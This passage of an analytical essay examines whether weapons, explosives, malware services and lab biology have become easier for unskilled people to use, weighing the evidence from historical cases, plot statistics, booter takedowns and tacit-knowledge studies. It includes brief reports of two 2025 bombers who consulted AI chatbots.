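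- accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and effective;
- useful in many contexts, and part of a cluster of technologies that strengthen one another;
- symbolically resonant, and open to unexpected uses.

Only "simple to use" refers directly to skill. A simple weapon could still fail to spread because of its price, size or availability, so a fall in the required skill is at most one of several reasons for a weapon to spread. The Kalashnikov's popularity can't be used to measure how much training it saved, because the rifle was cheap and plentiful as well as simple. Hammes reports no comparison of how long recruits took to learn it and an earlier rifle.

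The Kalashnikov also does not fit neatly into Hammes's contrast between weapons from closed government programmes and openly sold commercial technology. It came from a closed military programme but spread anyway, because many governments built it and then lost or gave up control of it. The number of producers, and how strictly they control their stock, may matter more to a technology's spread than whether it began as a civilian one.

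### Guns made at home

Privately made firearms, which people assemble from kits or produce partly with 3D printers, reduce the skill needed to make a gun. They barely change the skill needed to fire one, which was already low. Their effect therefore depends on how easily people could otherwise get a finished gun. Few people need to make their own where shops or illegal dealers sell guns freely, but in a country with strict controls and a small black market, easier manufacture makes those controls less effective.

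Finished guns are common in the United States, so home-made guns matter there mainly because they can lack serial numbers and let their makers avoid background checks. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, decided in March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some gun kits as firearms. According to the Court's opinion, police forces submitted about 1,600 home-made "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The federal firearms bureau, the ATF, counted more than 27,000 in 2023.

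Those counts show that privately made guns became much more common among the weapons police recover, though part of the rise may come from police learning to recognise and report them. The counts reveal little about 3D printing, because they also include guns made from commercial kits, for which a factory has done most of the difficult work. They also don't show how many people tried to make a gun and failed.

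Building a gun that fires may take fairly little skill, but building one as reliable as a factory rifle takes considerably more. In October 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with several guns he had built himself. They jammed repeatedly and he could not get through the door, but he used them to murder two people nearby.

### A wide gap, but few measurements

For most of their history, firearms have taken much more skill to develop than to use. Gunmakers took about a century to get from the first hand-cannon to the matchlock, which by Guilmartin's estimate an ordinary recruit could learn to use in days. If that is roughly right, the skill needed to fire a gun could not fall much further. Later improvements have mostly made the same user more dangerous, because guns fire faster, shoot farther and fail less often. The skill needed falls steeply only if the task is defined as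 killing at a distance with any available weapon, so that the comparison includes the bow.

There is surprisingly little evidence for that fall, given how often people cite it. Guilmartin's "few days" and "many years" are a historian's judgements, and he based the second on a way of life as well as training. The English sources don't allow a fair comparison, since nearly all the men they describe had grown up with bows. Bow vs. Musket was written by someone who shoots both weapons and is more accurate with a musket despite having practised more with a bow, but who also has a lot of experience with other guns. Asked whether complete beginners would take equally long to become useful soldiers with either weapon, the writer did not know, and suggested looking in the records of Qing China. The Qing army apparently gave formal training to both archers and musketeers, sometimes on the same ranges,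 so one of its commanders may have written down how long each took.

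## Explosives, their supply and their regulation

A person may be unable to use a weapon because they lack the skill or because they cannot get one. The Kalashnikov was both simple and plentiful, so it is hard to tell how much each quality contributed to its spread. The effects of skill and supply are easier to separate with explosives. Dynamite went on sale as a finished product in the late 1860s, its supply grew for decades, and some governments later restricted it. Each change affected who could get explosives, whether or not anyone's skill had changed.

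### Dynamite as a factory product

Alfred Nobel developed dynamite to give civil engineers a safer and more powerful explosive than those in use, according to *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of scholarly reviews of Cronin's *Power to the People*. Making a high explosive was dangerous work for specialists, but Nobel's factories did it, so customers only had to learn how to handle the product.

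Dynamite greatly reduced the skill needed to misuse explosives, and did so immediately for anyone who could buy it. Its later spread depended mostly on access. Nobel tried to keep control through patents and by building his own factories around the world, but competitors copied the product, and at one point there were as many as 125 varieties. Governments were reluctant to restrict dynamite, even after a series of accidents and attacks, because railways and mines depended on it.

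Armies had less use for dynamite because, according to Cronin, they wanted long-range artillery and found the explosive too shattering and unstable for it. Revolutionaries therefore developed small bombs before the military did, and Hammes thinks this is why their attacks kept surprising the authorities, whose own experts had not built such weapons. In 1881 the Russian group Narodnaya Volya used dynamite to assassinate Tsar Alexander II. The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse says in BackStory's *Blasts from the Past* that anarchists saw dynamite as "the great equalizer" between the people and formal military forces.

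Anybody could buy dynamite, which made these campaigns possible but doesn't explain when they happened. The tsar was killed about fourteen years after dynamite was patented, and the worst French attacks came a decade after that. *No one is safe*, a chapter on the anarchist violence of the 1890s, connects the French attacks to radical magazines that promoted dynamite and to young men left unemployed by the recession. The bomber known as Ravachol inspired others to attack the Chamber of Deputies and Parisian cafés. Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* attributes the birth of modern terrorism in Europe to mass-market newspapers as well as dynamite.

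### Bombings near factories

Hammes writes that the vast majority of the 1,291 reported bombings in Cronin's data took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This is Cronin's best-known evidence on supply. Hammes gives no period for these bombings, and the dates 1867 to 1934 in the same review belong to a separate count of attacks in the United States. The roundtable reviewers praise the research on dynamite, and Law commends Cronin for publishing the data, but none of them tests the finding about distance.

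The finding fits the idea that bombers depended on a nearby supply, but a circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, more than the area of England. In an industrial region with several factories, nearly everyone may have lived within 150 miles of one.

The share of bombings near factories should be compared with the share of people who lived there. Suppose 90% of bombings happened within 150 miles of a factory. If 90% of the population also lived within that distance, bombings were no more common per person there than farther away. If only 60% did, bombings were six times as common per person there.

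Even a sixfold difference could have another cause. Manufacturers had reasons to build near mines, railways and industrial towns, which were also where radical movements recruited. It would help to compare the number of bombings in a district before and after a factory opened there. It would also help to check whether shootings and stabbings by the same movements were just as concentrated around explosives factories. If they were, the supply of explosives could not be the reason for the difference.

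Distance from a factory is also a rough measure of access, because dynamite travelled by rail to distant mines and building sites. Some groups did not rely on what was sold near their targets. In the 1880s a New York faction of Irish nationalists bombed public buildings in Britain. Whelehan's *The Dynamiters* (2012) calls this the first urban bombing campaign in history. The bombs were homemade, although a homemade bomb can contain a factory-made explosive. According to History Ireland's *‘Scientific warfare or the quickest way to liberate Ireland’*, British consular dispatches from 1882 mention a "dynamite school of instruction" in Brooklyn. So these militants thought teaching people in person was worthwhile even when dynamite was on the market.

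### Regulation in Europe and the United States

Cronin credits regulation with reducing dynamite bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The United States did not regulate explosives effectively, and bombings continued there. Someone threw a bomb at police in Chicago's Haymarket Square in 1886, and by 1908 The New York Times was reporting about one bombing a month in that city. In 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed 30 people and wounded more than 300.

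If regulation did cause the difference, it worked by limiting access, since Europeans still knew how to use dynamite. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Hammes gives no count of European bombings. For the United States, Hammes reports 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. Chicago alone seems to have had four times that many in 1908. The national count presumably leaves out bombers with other motives, such as extortion.

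Regulation was also not the only difference. Hammes says the American bombings stopped once the country dealt with the social causes behind them. Similar reforms could have reduced bombings in Europe, and so could repression. Cronin describes how the Soviet government brutally crushed Russia's anarchists in the 1920s, which left few people who would buy dynamite for bombings. A convincing test would compare countries that introduced controls at different dates and check whether bombings fell after each change while other political violence did not.

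Deborah Avant, one of the roundtable's reviewers, objects more generally that the qualities that attract violent groups to a technology, such as low cost and ease of use, also make it useful to everyone else. This is a serious problem for any rule that makes a product worse or rarer. Explosives are an easier case than most, because the main legitimate buyers are mines, quarries and builders, and regulators can license them to keep buying.

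### When buyers have to become makers

When controls on explosives force would-be users to make what they could once buy, the required skill rises again, and making the explosive becomes the hardest step.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in a population of a million, 100,000 people could use a finished explosive, 1,000 of them could also make one, and access is unrelated to skill.

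| Share who can get the product | Can use it and get it | Cannot get it but could make it | Total capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 950 | 5,950 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 1,099 |

Stricter control reduces the number of capable people by more than four-fifths without changing anyone's abilities. Further restrictions on finished explosives would achieve very little, because nearly everyone still capable can make their own. To reduce the number further, a government would have to control the materials or detect people while they are working. Better instructions would also matter far more than they did when anyone could buy dynamite.

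*Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010* (Jordan, 2012) examined 85 attacks and plots, about two-thirds of which involved explosives or plans to use them. Industrial explosives were hard to get, and trying to buy them risked discovery, so plotters mostly chose to make their own.

Some attackers still got past the barrier. The Madrid train bombers of 2004 used industrial explosives obtained through a former miner, and the London bombers of 2005 made their own. By Jordan's count, these two attacks killed 243 people. The Madrid case also shows that the invented example is too simple in one respect. Miners have both the access and the skill, so one corrupt insider can get a whole group past a restriction.

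### Whether instructions replace practice

If controls on finished explosives leave would-be bombers to make their own, the effect of those controls depends largely on whether people can learn to make explosives from a text. Manuals have long circulated. Ann Larabee's *The Wrong Hands* (2015), a history of popular weapons manuals, describes how handbooks made weapons such as dynamite available to people with violent aims. In the roundtable, Law calls it the most important predecessor to Cronin's book.

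In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, the political scientist Michael Kenney argues that such texts teach only part of what an attacker needs. Kenney uses two Greek words, *techne* and *métis*, for the parts. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge that does not vary from place to place, and is roughly the same as explicit knowledge. *Métis* is practical know-how, which is close to tacit knowledge but depends on local conditions. Kenney did five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, and interviewed militants as well as dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts.

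Kenney compares two British plots. Medical doctors were behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007, while petty criminals carried out the 2005 London bombings, which killed 56 people, including the bombers. Kenney attributes the difference in outcome to bomb-making skill. The comparison illustrates why schooling is a poor measure of ability at a specific task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because two of the 2005 bombers had also trained in Pakistan.

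*Métis* is broader than tacit knowledge of explosives. Kenney includes fluency in the local language, knowing how to rent a flat without attracting attention, and the contacts that several of the Madrid bombers had made as drug dealers. These probably helped. But contacts are a form of access, and a category that includes both contacts and manual skill can explain almost any successful attack after the event.

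People in hiding seldom get enough practice because it makes noise, leaves traces and worries the neighbours. Some trainers therefore let students fire weapons or set off explosives only on the last day of a course, which protects the group but leaves its members inexperienced. Their inexperience leads to mistakes that an alert officer may notice. By making practice risky, policing can keep people from gaining the required skill even when instructions are freely available.

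*Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010) concludes from this that the internet is of limited value as a source of operational know-how. Jordan agrees that people who had been to training camps were a significantly greater threat than instructions on radical websites. But Hammes writes that the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 built their bomb from instructions in an al-Qaeda online magazine. This case shows that written instructions are sometimes enough, though not how many other readers tried and failed.

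Kenney's fieldwork also describes the internet of the 2000s. *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, 2016) found that more terrorists were receiving instruction online than before. A learner who can question an experienced person over the internet gets some of what a camp would provide, although nobody can correct what they do with their hands. Learning this way did not necessarily make plotters more competent.

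### How often plots fail for lack of skill

Jordan divided the 85 European incidents into three groups. Police disrupted 63 before the plotters could act, 19 failed, and the attackers carried out 3 as planned. The following counts come from Jordan's percentages for each kind of attacker.

| Attackers | Disrupted | Failed | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells linked to a larger organisation | 34 | 5 | 2 |
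| Independent cells | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Individuals acting alone | 6 | 9 | 0 |

Of the 22 incidents that police did not disrupt, 19 (86%) failed. Lone attackers were harder to detect, so more of them reached the final stages, but none succeeded. Jordan attributes their failure to a lack of professionalism and expert support.

The 86% is not the failure rate of unskilled bomb-makers. Jordan counts an incident as failed if the attackers were on the verge of acting, which can include people whose skill was never fully tested. The failures also include the stabbing of a British MP who survived. One man in Italy was responsible for four of the nine lone failures. Without him, lone attackers failed in 5 of 11 incidents, and police disrupted the other 6.

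The disrupted plots are an even larger problem, because nobody knows how many would have worked. Petter Nesser, who has built a chronology of European plots since 2003, says in the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* that most plots that derail do so because security services intervene. Some derail because the plotters change their minds or make mistakes, a few of them very amateurish. Security services disproportionately stop complicated plots by groups, including bomb plots. In one study Nesser cites, lone attackers went undetected in 57% of cases and groups in 26%.

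Police therefore stop many of the people most likely to be able to build a bomb before anyone sees whether they could. But Kenney's argument implies that clumsiness led police to some of these plotters. The American research centre START tries to separate the causes in its database of jihadist plots in the United States. START (2017) calls a plot "failed" if something the perpetrators did stopped it, and "foiled" if someone else intervened. This does not isolate skill, because "failed" covers both mechanical mistakes and changes of mind, and a plot that someone else stopped after a beginner's error would count as "foiled".

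Attackers also choose their methods partly based on what they are able to carry out. *The Modus Operandi of Jihadi Terrorists in Europe*, which covers 122 incidents from 1994 to 2013, found that weapons and types of attack were becoming more diverse. If less capable people switch to knives or vehicles, those who still attempt bombs will be the more capable ones, and a smaller share of bomb plots could fail even if bombs are no easier to make.

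An attack can still kill many people even if most attempts fail. In July 2011, the year after Jordan's period ends, Anders Breivik, a far-right extremist acting alone, killed 77 people in Norway with a bomb and firearms. Most of them were shot. Chatham House (2016) treats this as a highly unusual success among mostly ineffective lone-actor plots, and attributes it partly to Breivik's organisation and discipline. Breivik also had trouble getting weapons. He had earlier gone to Prague to buy them from organised criminals and come back without any.

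### Two attackers who consulted chatbots

In 2025 American authorities said that the perpetrators of two explosions had consulted AI chatbots. The first was a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January. The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025) reported that the local sheriff saw "clear evidence" that the soldier had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that the chatbot had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

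Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the chatbot made a difference. Collecting and explaining public information can save a person time and prevent mistakes, but he might have found the same answers with a search engine. He was also a poor example of a novice, since Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025) describes him as highly decorated.

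The second case was the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May. According to a federal complaint, the bomber had asked an AI chat application about explosives in January, as reported in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). The Justice Department charged another man, alleging that he sent the bomber large quantities of materials for making explosives.

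The bomber's questions to the chatbot show that he wanted technical knowledge, but not whether the answers were correct, whether he followed them or what he already knew. The complaint has more detail about access to the material, which the alleged supplier had started buying in October 2022, more than two years before the bomber questioned the chatbot.

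## Malware kits and services

Malicious software costs almost nothing to copy, unlike bomb material, which somebody has to make, move and store. Once an expert has written a program that works, everyone who receives it has the same product. The skill needed should therefore fall at least as fast in computer crime as anywhere else, and the best-known diagram of such a decline comes from computer security.

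### The CERT chart

The chart comes from the CERT Coordination Center, which the US Defense Department's research agency founded in 1988 after the first major security incident on the internet. It appeared in a January 2000 report and again in *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (Lipson, 2002). From 1980 to 2000, a line for "attack sophistication" rises past techniques from password guessing to attacks coordinated across many computers, while a line for "intruder knowledge" falls. Lipson, who worked at CERT, explains both trends by saying that sophisticated attackers routinely build scripts and toolkits, which novices then run with a click of the mouse.

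The idea was older than the chart. *Information Security* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, printed a similar figure from the Defense Department, with a caption saying that attackers need less knowledge as tools become more sophisticated. A 1997 conference slide, *Intruder Trends*, listed "transferring expertise to novices" among intruders' activities.

The CERT chart is weak evidence. Its vertical axis runs only from "low" to "high", and no data accompany it. Two different quantities share that axis, so readers can't compare the heights of the lines. A deskilling curve also has to follow one task, but the task in this chart changes over time.

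The falling line may not represent the skill required. The 1996 caption refers to the knowledge attackers need, but Lipson describes the knowledge of the *average* attacker, which can fall without anything becoming easier. If 900 beginners with one year of experience each join 100 attackers with ten years each, the average drops from 10 years to 1.9, even if the beginners only attempt things that were always easy. The internet grew from four connected sites in 1969 to about 147 million computers in January 2002, so a great many beginners must have joined.

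The targets also changed. According to Lipson, reasonably skilled administrators ran most of the early machines, while people with little or no security expertise ran a large and growing share of the later ones. That would make the typical computer easier to break into, but it isn't deskilling, because no tool has replaced anything the attacker used to know.

Measuring attackers' knowledge directly would have been very hard. From 1992 the Defense Department's information systems agency tested the department's own computers by attacking them. GAO reports that the agency made 38,000 attempts and got in 65% of the time. The targeted organisations noticed 988 of these intrusions and reported 267, about 1% of all the successful attacks. If real intrusions were as hard to notice, researchers could have studied only a small and probably clumsy minority of attackers.

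The rising line for attack sophistication is also questionable, because almost everyone describes attacks as sophisticated. In *A "sophisticated attack"?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) point out that they have reasons to do so: victims want to look blameless, police want to explain why a case was hard, and security companies have products to sell. When intruders stole customer data from the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company called them very smart and increasingly sophisticated. The intruders were teenagers using a method that had existed since before they were born. In American fraud cases, the share that courts judged sophisticated rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 11.7% in 2013. Collier and Clayton cite legal research that attributes this rise to a falling threshold rather than cleverer fraud.

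The slope of the line deserves no weight, but the CERT staff's judgement that tools were letting novices use experts' knowledge deserves some. The staff saw far more attacks than most people, handling 52,658 incidents in 2001 alone.

### The life of a single flaw

A second drawing in Lipson's report comes closer to a deskilling curve because it follows a single software flaw. The height of the curve is the number of incidents. An expert intruder discovers the flaw and breaks into a few systems. Crude tools begin to circulate, and novices use them. Then somebody automates the tools, and incidents peak. Security warnings and software patches bring the number down, while intruders move on to something new.

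This drawing has no data either, but CERT's incident records had already provided some. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) studied the three flaws with the most incidents between 1996 and 1999 and read the case summaries to confirm that intruders had got in.

| Software with the flaw | Disclosed | First known script | Reported intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web directory program | February 1996 | June 1996 | Rose from August 1996, continued until November 1998 |
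| Mail server (first of two flaws) | March 1997 | May 1997 | Continued for a year or more |
| Internet name server | April 1998 | Almost two months later | Continued for about six months |

In all three cases a patch was available at least a month before sites reported intrusions. Arbaugh and colleagues conclude that widespread intrusions began when someone automated the attack, and that disclosure alone did not set them off. Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues found in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (2000) that one formula fitted the cumulative reports for all three flaws, so the timing seems to follow a common pattern.

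The findings call for caution because the study selected the most exploited flaws, so it would miss a flaw that somebody scripted but hardly anyone then used. It also relied on voluntary reports. And because a script can only be written after the flaw is discovered, its effect is hard to separate from the delayed effect of news about the flaw.

The web directory program does not fit the deskilling explanation well, because its flaw was easy to exploit even without a script. Reports still rose only after the script appeared. Most of the reported intrusions did only the one limited thing the script did, although the flaw allowed much more, so Arbaugh and colleagues infer that people were running the script without understanding it. That is probably right, but it suggests that the script mainly saved its users the trouble of learning about the flaw, rather than replacing a difficult skill.

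The speed of the cycle also varies widely. According to Collier and Clayton, criminals take years to adapt most truly new attacks, or never use them on any scale. In rare cases, such as the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 and the Log4j flaw of 2021, attackers hit very large numbers of systems within hours. Academics and security professionals, who publish their findings, and states, which don't, discover nearly all the new types of attack, so the expert at the start of the cycle is usually not an intruder.

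### Kits that expire

Unlike a rifle or a stick of dynamite, a malware kit tends to lose its value once people learn how it works, because it works only on computers that still have the flaws it exploits. Once the owner of a computer has patched a flaw, even an expert can't exploit it there, so the attacker needs another one. If nobody has written a tool for the new flaw, the attacker has to be an expert or find an expert to help. The skill needed to attack a well-maintained computer may therefore fall and rise repeatedly.

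Someone who doesn't care which computer they break into is in a better position. If Rᵢ(t) is the skill needed at date t to exploit flaw i on some computer that still has it, then the skill needed to break into *some* computer is the lowest of these values:

R(t) = min(R₁(t), R₂(t), …, Rₙ(t))

A single old flaw keeps R(t) low if attacks on it are fully automated, however hard the other flaws are to exploit. R(t) rises only when the last easy target is gone, and owners are slow to patch. Intrusions through the web directory program continued for more than two years after the fix. CERT Coordination Center's *Overview of Attack Trends* reported in 2002 that the number of newly discovered flaws was more than doubling each year, so new tools could arrive before the old ones stopped working. In 2011 the British government said that at least 80% of successful attacks exploited weaknesses that simple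 good practice would have avoided.

Automation can also greatly increase the harm that one skilled author can do without enabling less skilled people to take part. According to CERT, before 2000 a person had to start each new round of an attack. The Code Red worm, a program that spread by itself, infected more than 250,000 systems in nine hours on 19 July 2001.

### From shared scripts to rented services

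Hackers at first mostly shared scripts and taught each other. Later, some worked through lists of known flaws, packaged tools for breaking into machines, and sold them to people who could not have written them. Others sold phishing kits, which imitate a real website to collect passwords. According to Collier and Clayton, these kits have barely changed in 15 years. The sellers rarely write code from scratch and compete largely on ease of use, flash sales and graphics such as skulls.

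Sellers then began renting out the attack itself. Possibly the earliest full service of this kind was the *booter*, a website that charges a fee to flood a target with traffic until the target's connection fails. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes how young people who would once have learned to do this, or bought a tool for it, now buy the attack. The post puts the remaining skill barrier at "near zero".

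Subscriptions to DDoS-for-hire services start at a few dollars a month, and about $20 buys a month of unlimited use, according to Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes and is often too weak to shut down a major site, though it can block a home connection or an unprotected server. Customers have included teenagers disrupting online school exams and players knocking their opponents out of games. The skill needed to cause this kind of harm has fallen almost as far as it can, but the skill needed to cause more serious harm may not have fallen as far.

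Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. Suppliers of ransomware services provide the software and most of the supporting systems, but the buyer still has to get the software into the victim's network, set the ransom, collect it and launder it. If those steps are the hardest, the service lowers the required skill only a little.

### Hired skill is still skill

Kits and services both reduce what the customer has to know. A kit contains the know-how and keeps working for a while if its author disappears. With a service, the provider keeps the know-how and the customer pays the provider to use it.

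Suppose one skilled provider serves 10,000 customers. None of them needs much skill, but every attack depends on the provider. If the provider retires and nobody takes over, all 10,000 have only their own skills to rely on again. They would lose much less if the provider had published the software, although someone would still have to run it. The source code of the Mirai malware, for example, appeared on a hacking forum. Collier and Clayton use Mirai to show how one skilled person can sharply lower the barrier for everyone else. They call the barrier "nonlinear" because if one person gets over it, others may not have to.

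The supply of attacks seems to be concentrated. Among the booters that police seized in 2022 and 2023, ten received 97% of the automated requests. Some of those requests probably came from smaller services reselling the larger ones' capacity. This makes the providers look like a good target for the police, but it is less clear how much skill they have, and therefore how hard they would be to replace.

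### Who does the work

Collier and Clayton sort the people involved by the work they do. Very few do original research into flaws. A larger group of skilled intruders combines known techniques, and others build tools or run infrastructure. Most of the direct, serious harm comes from "entrepreneurs", who buy tools and services and turn them into a business. They need to be good at marketing, choosing victims and organising a scheme, but they don't have to understand the technology. Below them are beginners who can just about follow a guide.

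Collier and Clayton describe a 17-year-old schoolboy in Lincolnshire who set up a fake gift-voucher website in April 2020 and took £6,000 in a week. Police found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer and payment accounts that had received £323,000. The police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated, but Collier and Clayton consider it run-of-the-mill.

They also doubt the "trickle-down" theory behind Lipson's explanation, in which a small technical elite builds tools for everyone else. They accept that a few skilled people have an outsized influence, but argue that cutting-edge techniques seldom spread and that even most tool builders show little sophistication. People who run illicit infrastructure often try things at random until something works, without ever learning why. Anyone who can automate the routine parts of the work gains a large advantage, and less skilled rivals may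 become their affiliates.

For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues studied the people who keep these services running, using interviews, forum posts and chat messages, including data from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They found that much of the work is tedious customer service, maintenance and system administration. The staff learn few advanced skills, gain little status among hackers, and are far more likely to leave because of burnout than arrest. A large workforce therefore doesn't show that the work requires much skill. However, the study may miss the most capable criminals, who have good reason not to chat on forums.

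The customers seem to know even less. When police seized booters in 2022 and 2023, they redirected the sites' addresses to a warning page hosted by Vu and colleagues, who could then study the traffic from people still trying to visit. Only about 2% of visits came through public services that hide a user's location, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign that the customers were unskilled. It may also be because booter users commonly believed, mistakenly, that they were doing nothing illegal.

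### What happened when police seized the booters

In December 2018 the FBI and its partners seized 15 booter sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary reduction in attacks. One of the booters quickly returned at a new address.

A larger operation began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and the Dutch police took 48 booters offline, about half of those then working. Of the 48, 25 came back after a median of 19 hours, but with 80% to 90% less traffic. Vu and colleagues compared the number of attacks before and after the takedown in four sets of records.

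| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoy computers | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot decoy computers | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Netscout, a security company (the type most associated with booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| The booters' own published figures | 55 million | 45 million |

All four declines were statistically significant, but none lasted longer than about six weeks. These figures may overstate the effect of the police operation, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four sources also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there had been no such operation, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit.

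In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, with a median delay of 42 hours, and the number of attacks hardly changed. Perhaps the remaining operators had learned how to respond to a seizure, or the less committed ones had already quit. A few operators who quit after the first operation advertised their source code for sale or looked for freelance programming work. Anyone who bought the code could have opened a new booter without writing the software.

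After the seizures, booter customers apparently found other sellers. Strict controls on explosives can force would-be users to make their own, but few booter customers could have built their own attack system, so attacks should have stayed low for a long time if that had been their only option. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both operations without growing much, and new small services made up the difference. Enough people could evidently set up a replacement, whether because they had the skill themselves or because they could resell someone else's capacity. Vu and colleagues can't rule out that some customers switched to other methods.

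A much cheaper measure may have worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018 the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts to warn people in Britain looking for booters that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, and the difference disappeared soon after the adverts ended. This was one campaign in one country, and something else could have caused the pause. If the adverts did cause it, they did so by deterring people, since almost anyone could still buy an attack.

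## Benchtop biology and hands-on skill

People still do much of the work in a biology laboratory by hand, and two people who follow the same instructions can get different results. A malware kit works the same way for every buyer because the buyer's computer carries out the steps. Laboratory kits, machines and standard parts may be making results depend less on who does the work. Biologists, security analysts and sociologists have argued since the early 2000s about how far this has gone and whether it helps people with no training.

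### Techniques that passed to students

Widely used genetic-engineering methods provide evidence of deskilling. By 2011, according to Tucker, scientists all over the world were using methods more than twenty years old, including gene cloning and PCR. A few of these methods had become easy enough for undergraduates and even advanced high-school students.

Chyba expected whole-genome synthesis to go the same way, and Gerald Epstein, a science policy analyst in Washington, thought it was already following the usual pattern, in which only a handful of top research groups can use a technique at first. Skilled technicians then simplify it, and eventually companies sell kits and services to "individuals with basic lab training". Mukunda and colleagues described synthetic biology as a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

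These were mostly forecasts, and Epstein's was about people with basic laboratory training, who are not novices. If a technique once took a leading research group and now takes one person with a biology degree, it requires much less skill than it did, but most people still can't do it.

Synthetic biologists also tried to bring more people into the field. In the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), student teams design biological systems and try to make them work in living cells. The competition began in 2003 with a few teams from American universities and had 118 teams from 26 countries by 2010. In May 2008, amateurs in Cambridge, Massachusetts, founded DIYbio ("do-it-yourself biology"), which soon had chapters in Bangalore, London, Madrid and Singapore. The group had more than 2,000 members by 2014, though Jefferson and colleagues note that far fewer did experiments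 regularly. Most of those who did worked in shared community laboratories rather than at home.

This growth shows that many people wanted to do biology and could find somewhere to do it. It is weaker evidence that biology had become easier. The number of iGEM teams could have risen because more universities paid for them, even if each student needed as much teaching as before.

### What students and amateurs found hard

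Sociologists who spent time with iGEM teams saw how much teaching the students needed. Jefferson and colleagues describe Balmer and Bulpin's study of one undergraduate team. One student planned to work mainly on computer models and get some laboratory experience, but gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics and then apply them. As deadlines approached, team members stuck to the procedures they already knew because teaching someone else took time.

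Cockerton followed two student teams in 2009 and saw long cycles of failed experiments, partly because a standard part that worked in one laboratory might not work in another. Teams also usually had considerable guidance from senior academics, so a winning project is poor evidence of what students could do alone.

Amateurs ran into similar trouble. A group in Manchester tested a home-made PCR machine against a kit and a university's commercial machine. They found that the hardest part was transferring samples with a micropipette, a hand-held tool for measuring very small volumes of liquid. The more experienced members said it had taken them weeks to learn the technique. The machine automated work that had once required "golden hands", but its users still had to learn this simpler manual skill.

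Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares learning laboratory biology to an apprenticeship in plumbing or surgery, and reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts at pipetting before it works. Each attempt is quick, so a student might make 50 in an afternoon or two. A reader who had worked with DNA commented that the essay exaggerated the difficulty and that basic hand-eye coordination and some familiarity with the tool were enough for the vast majority of solutions.

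Many "amateur" biologists are not beginners. *Garage scientists benefit society* (Henry, 2013) describes a Wilson Center survey in which almost a third of hobbyists also had full-time jobs in government-funded or private organisations. Jefferson and colleagues write that the hobbyists who attempt more sophisticated experiments tend to be trained biologists. One exception is a guest on the podcast EBRC In Translation who works on plant bioengineering, has no formal degree and is entirely self-taught.

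### Knowledge that stays with people and teams

The leading sceptics, Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, base their case on evidence from professional laboratories and state weapons programmes. Vogel interviewed the researchers at Stony Brook University who made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002. She found that they had relied on craft skills built up over years, although many commentators had treated their paper as a recipe that anyone could follow. She also found that the published protocols did not indicate how much these skills mattered.

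This is good evidence that written protocols leave things out, as the articles on the TEA laser did. But Vogel studied the first people to do something, who usually need the most skill. Sceptics cite another first, the bacterial genome of more than a million DNA units that the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2010. Venter said a team of highly skilled biologists had to develop new methods at each stage, through long trial and error. Neither case shows how much skill the same work would take twenty years later.

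A Soviet example is more useful here because the people involved were trying to repeat what colleagues had already done. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute designed a biological weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not produce it until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years, and the whole transfer took five, even with the state's money.

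Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes such delays partly to a large project's reliance on communal knowledge. In this view, no single person can hold all the know-how the project needs, and this shared knowledge tends to disappear when the team's members separate. An organisation's working habits can also help people learn from each other or prevent it. Secrecy makes the problem worse because a group that hides its work from outsiders, and often from its own members, has fewer chances to learn. Some of the Soviet delay may therefore reflect how the programme was run rather than how difficult the work was.

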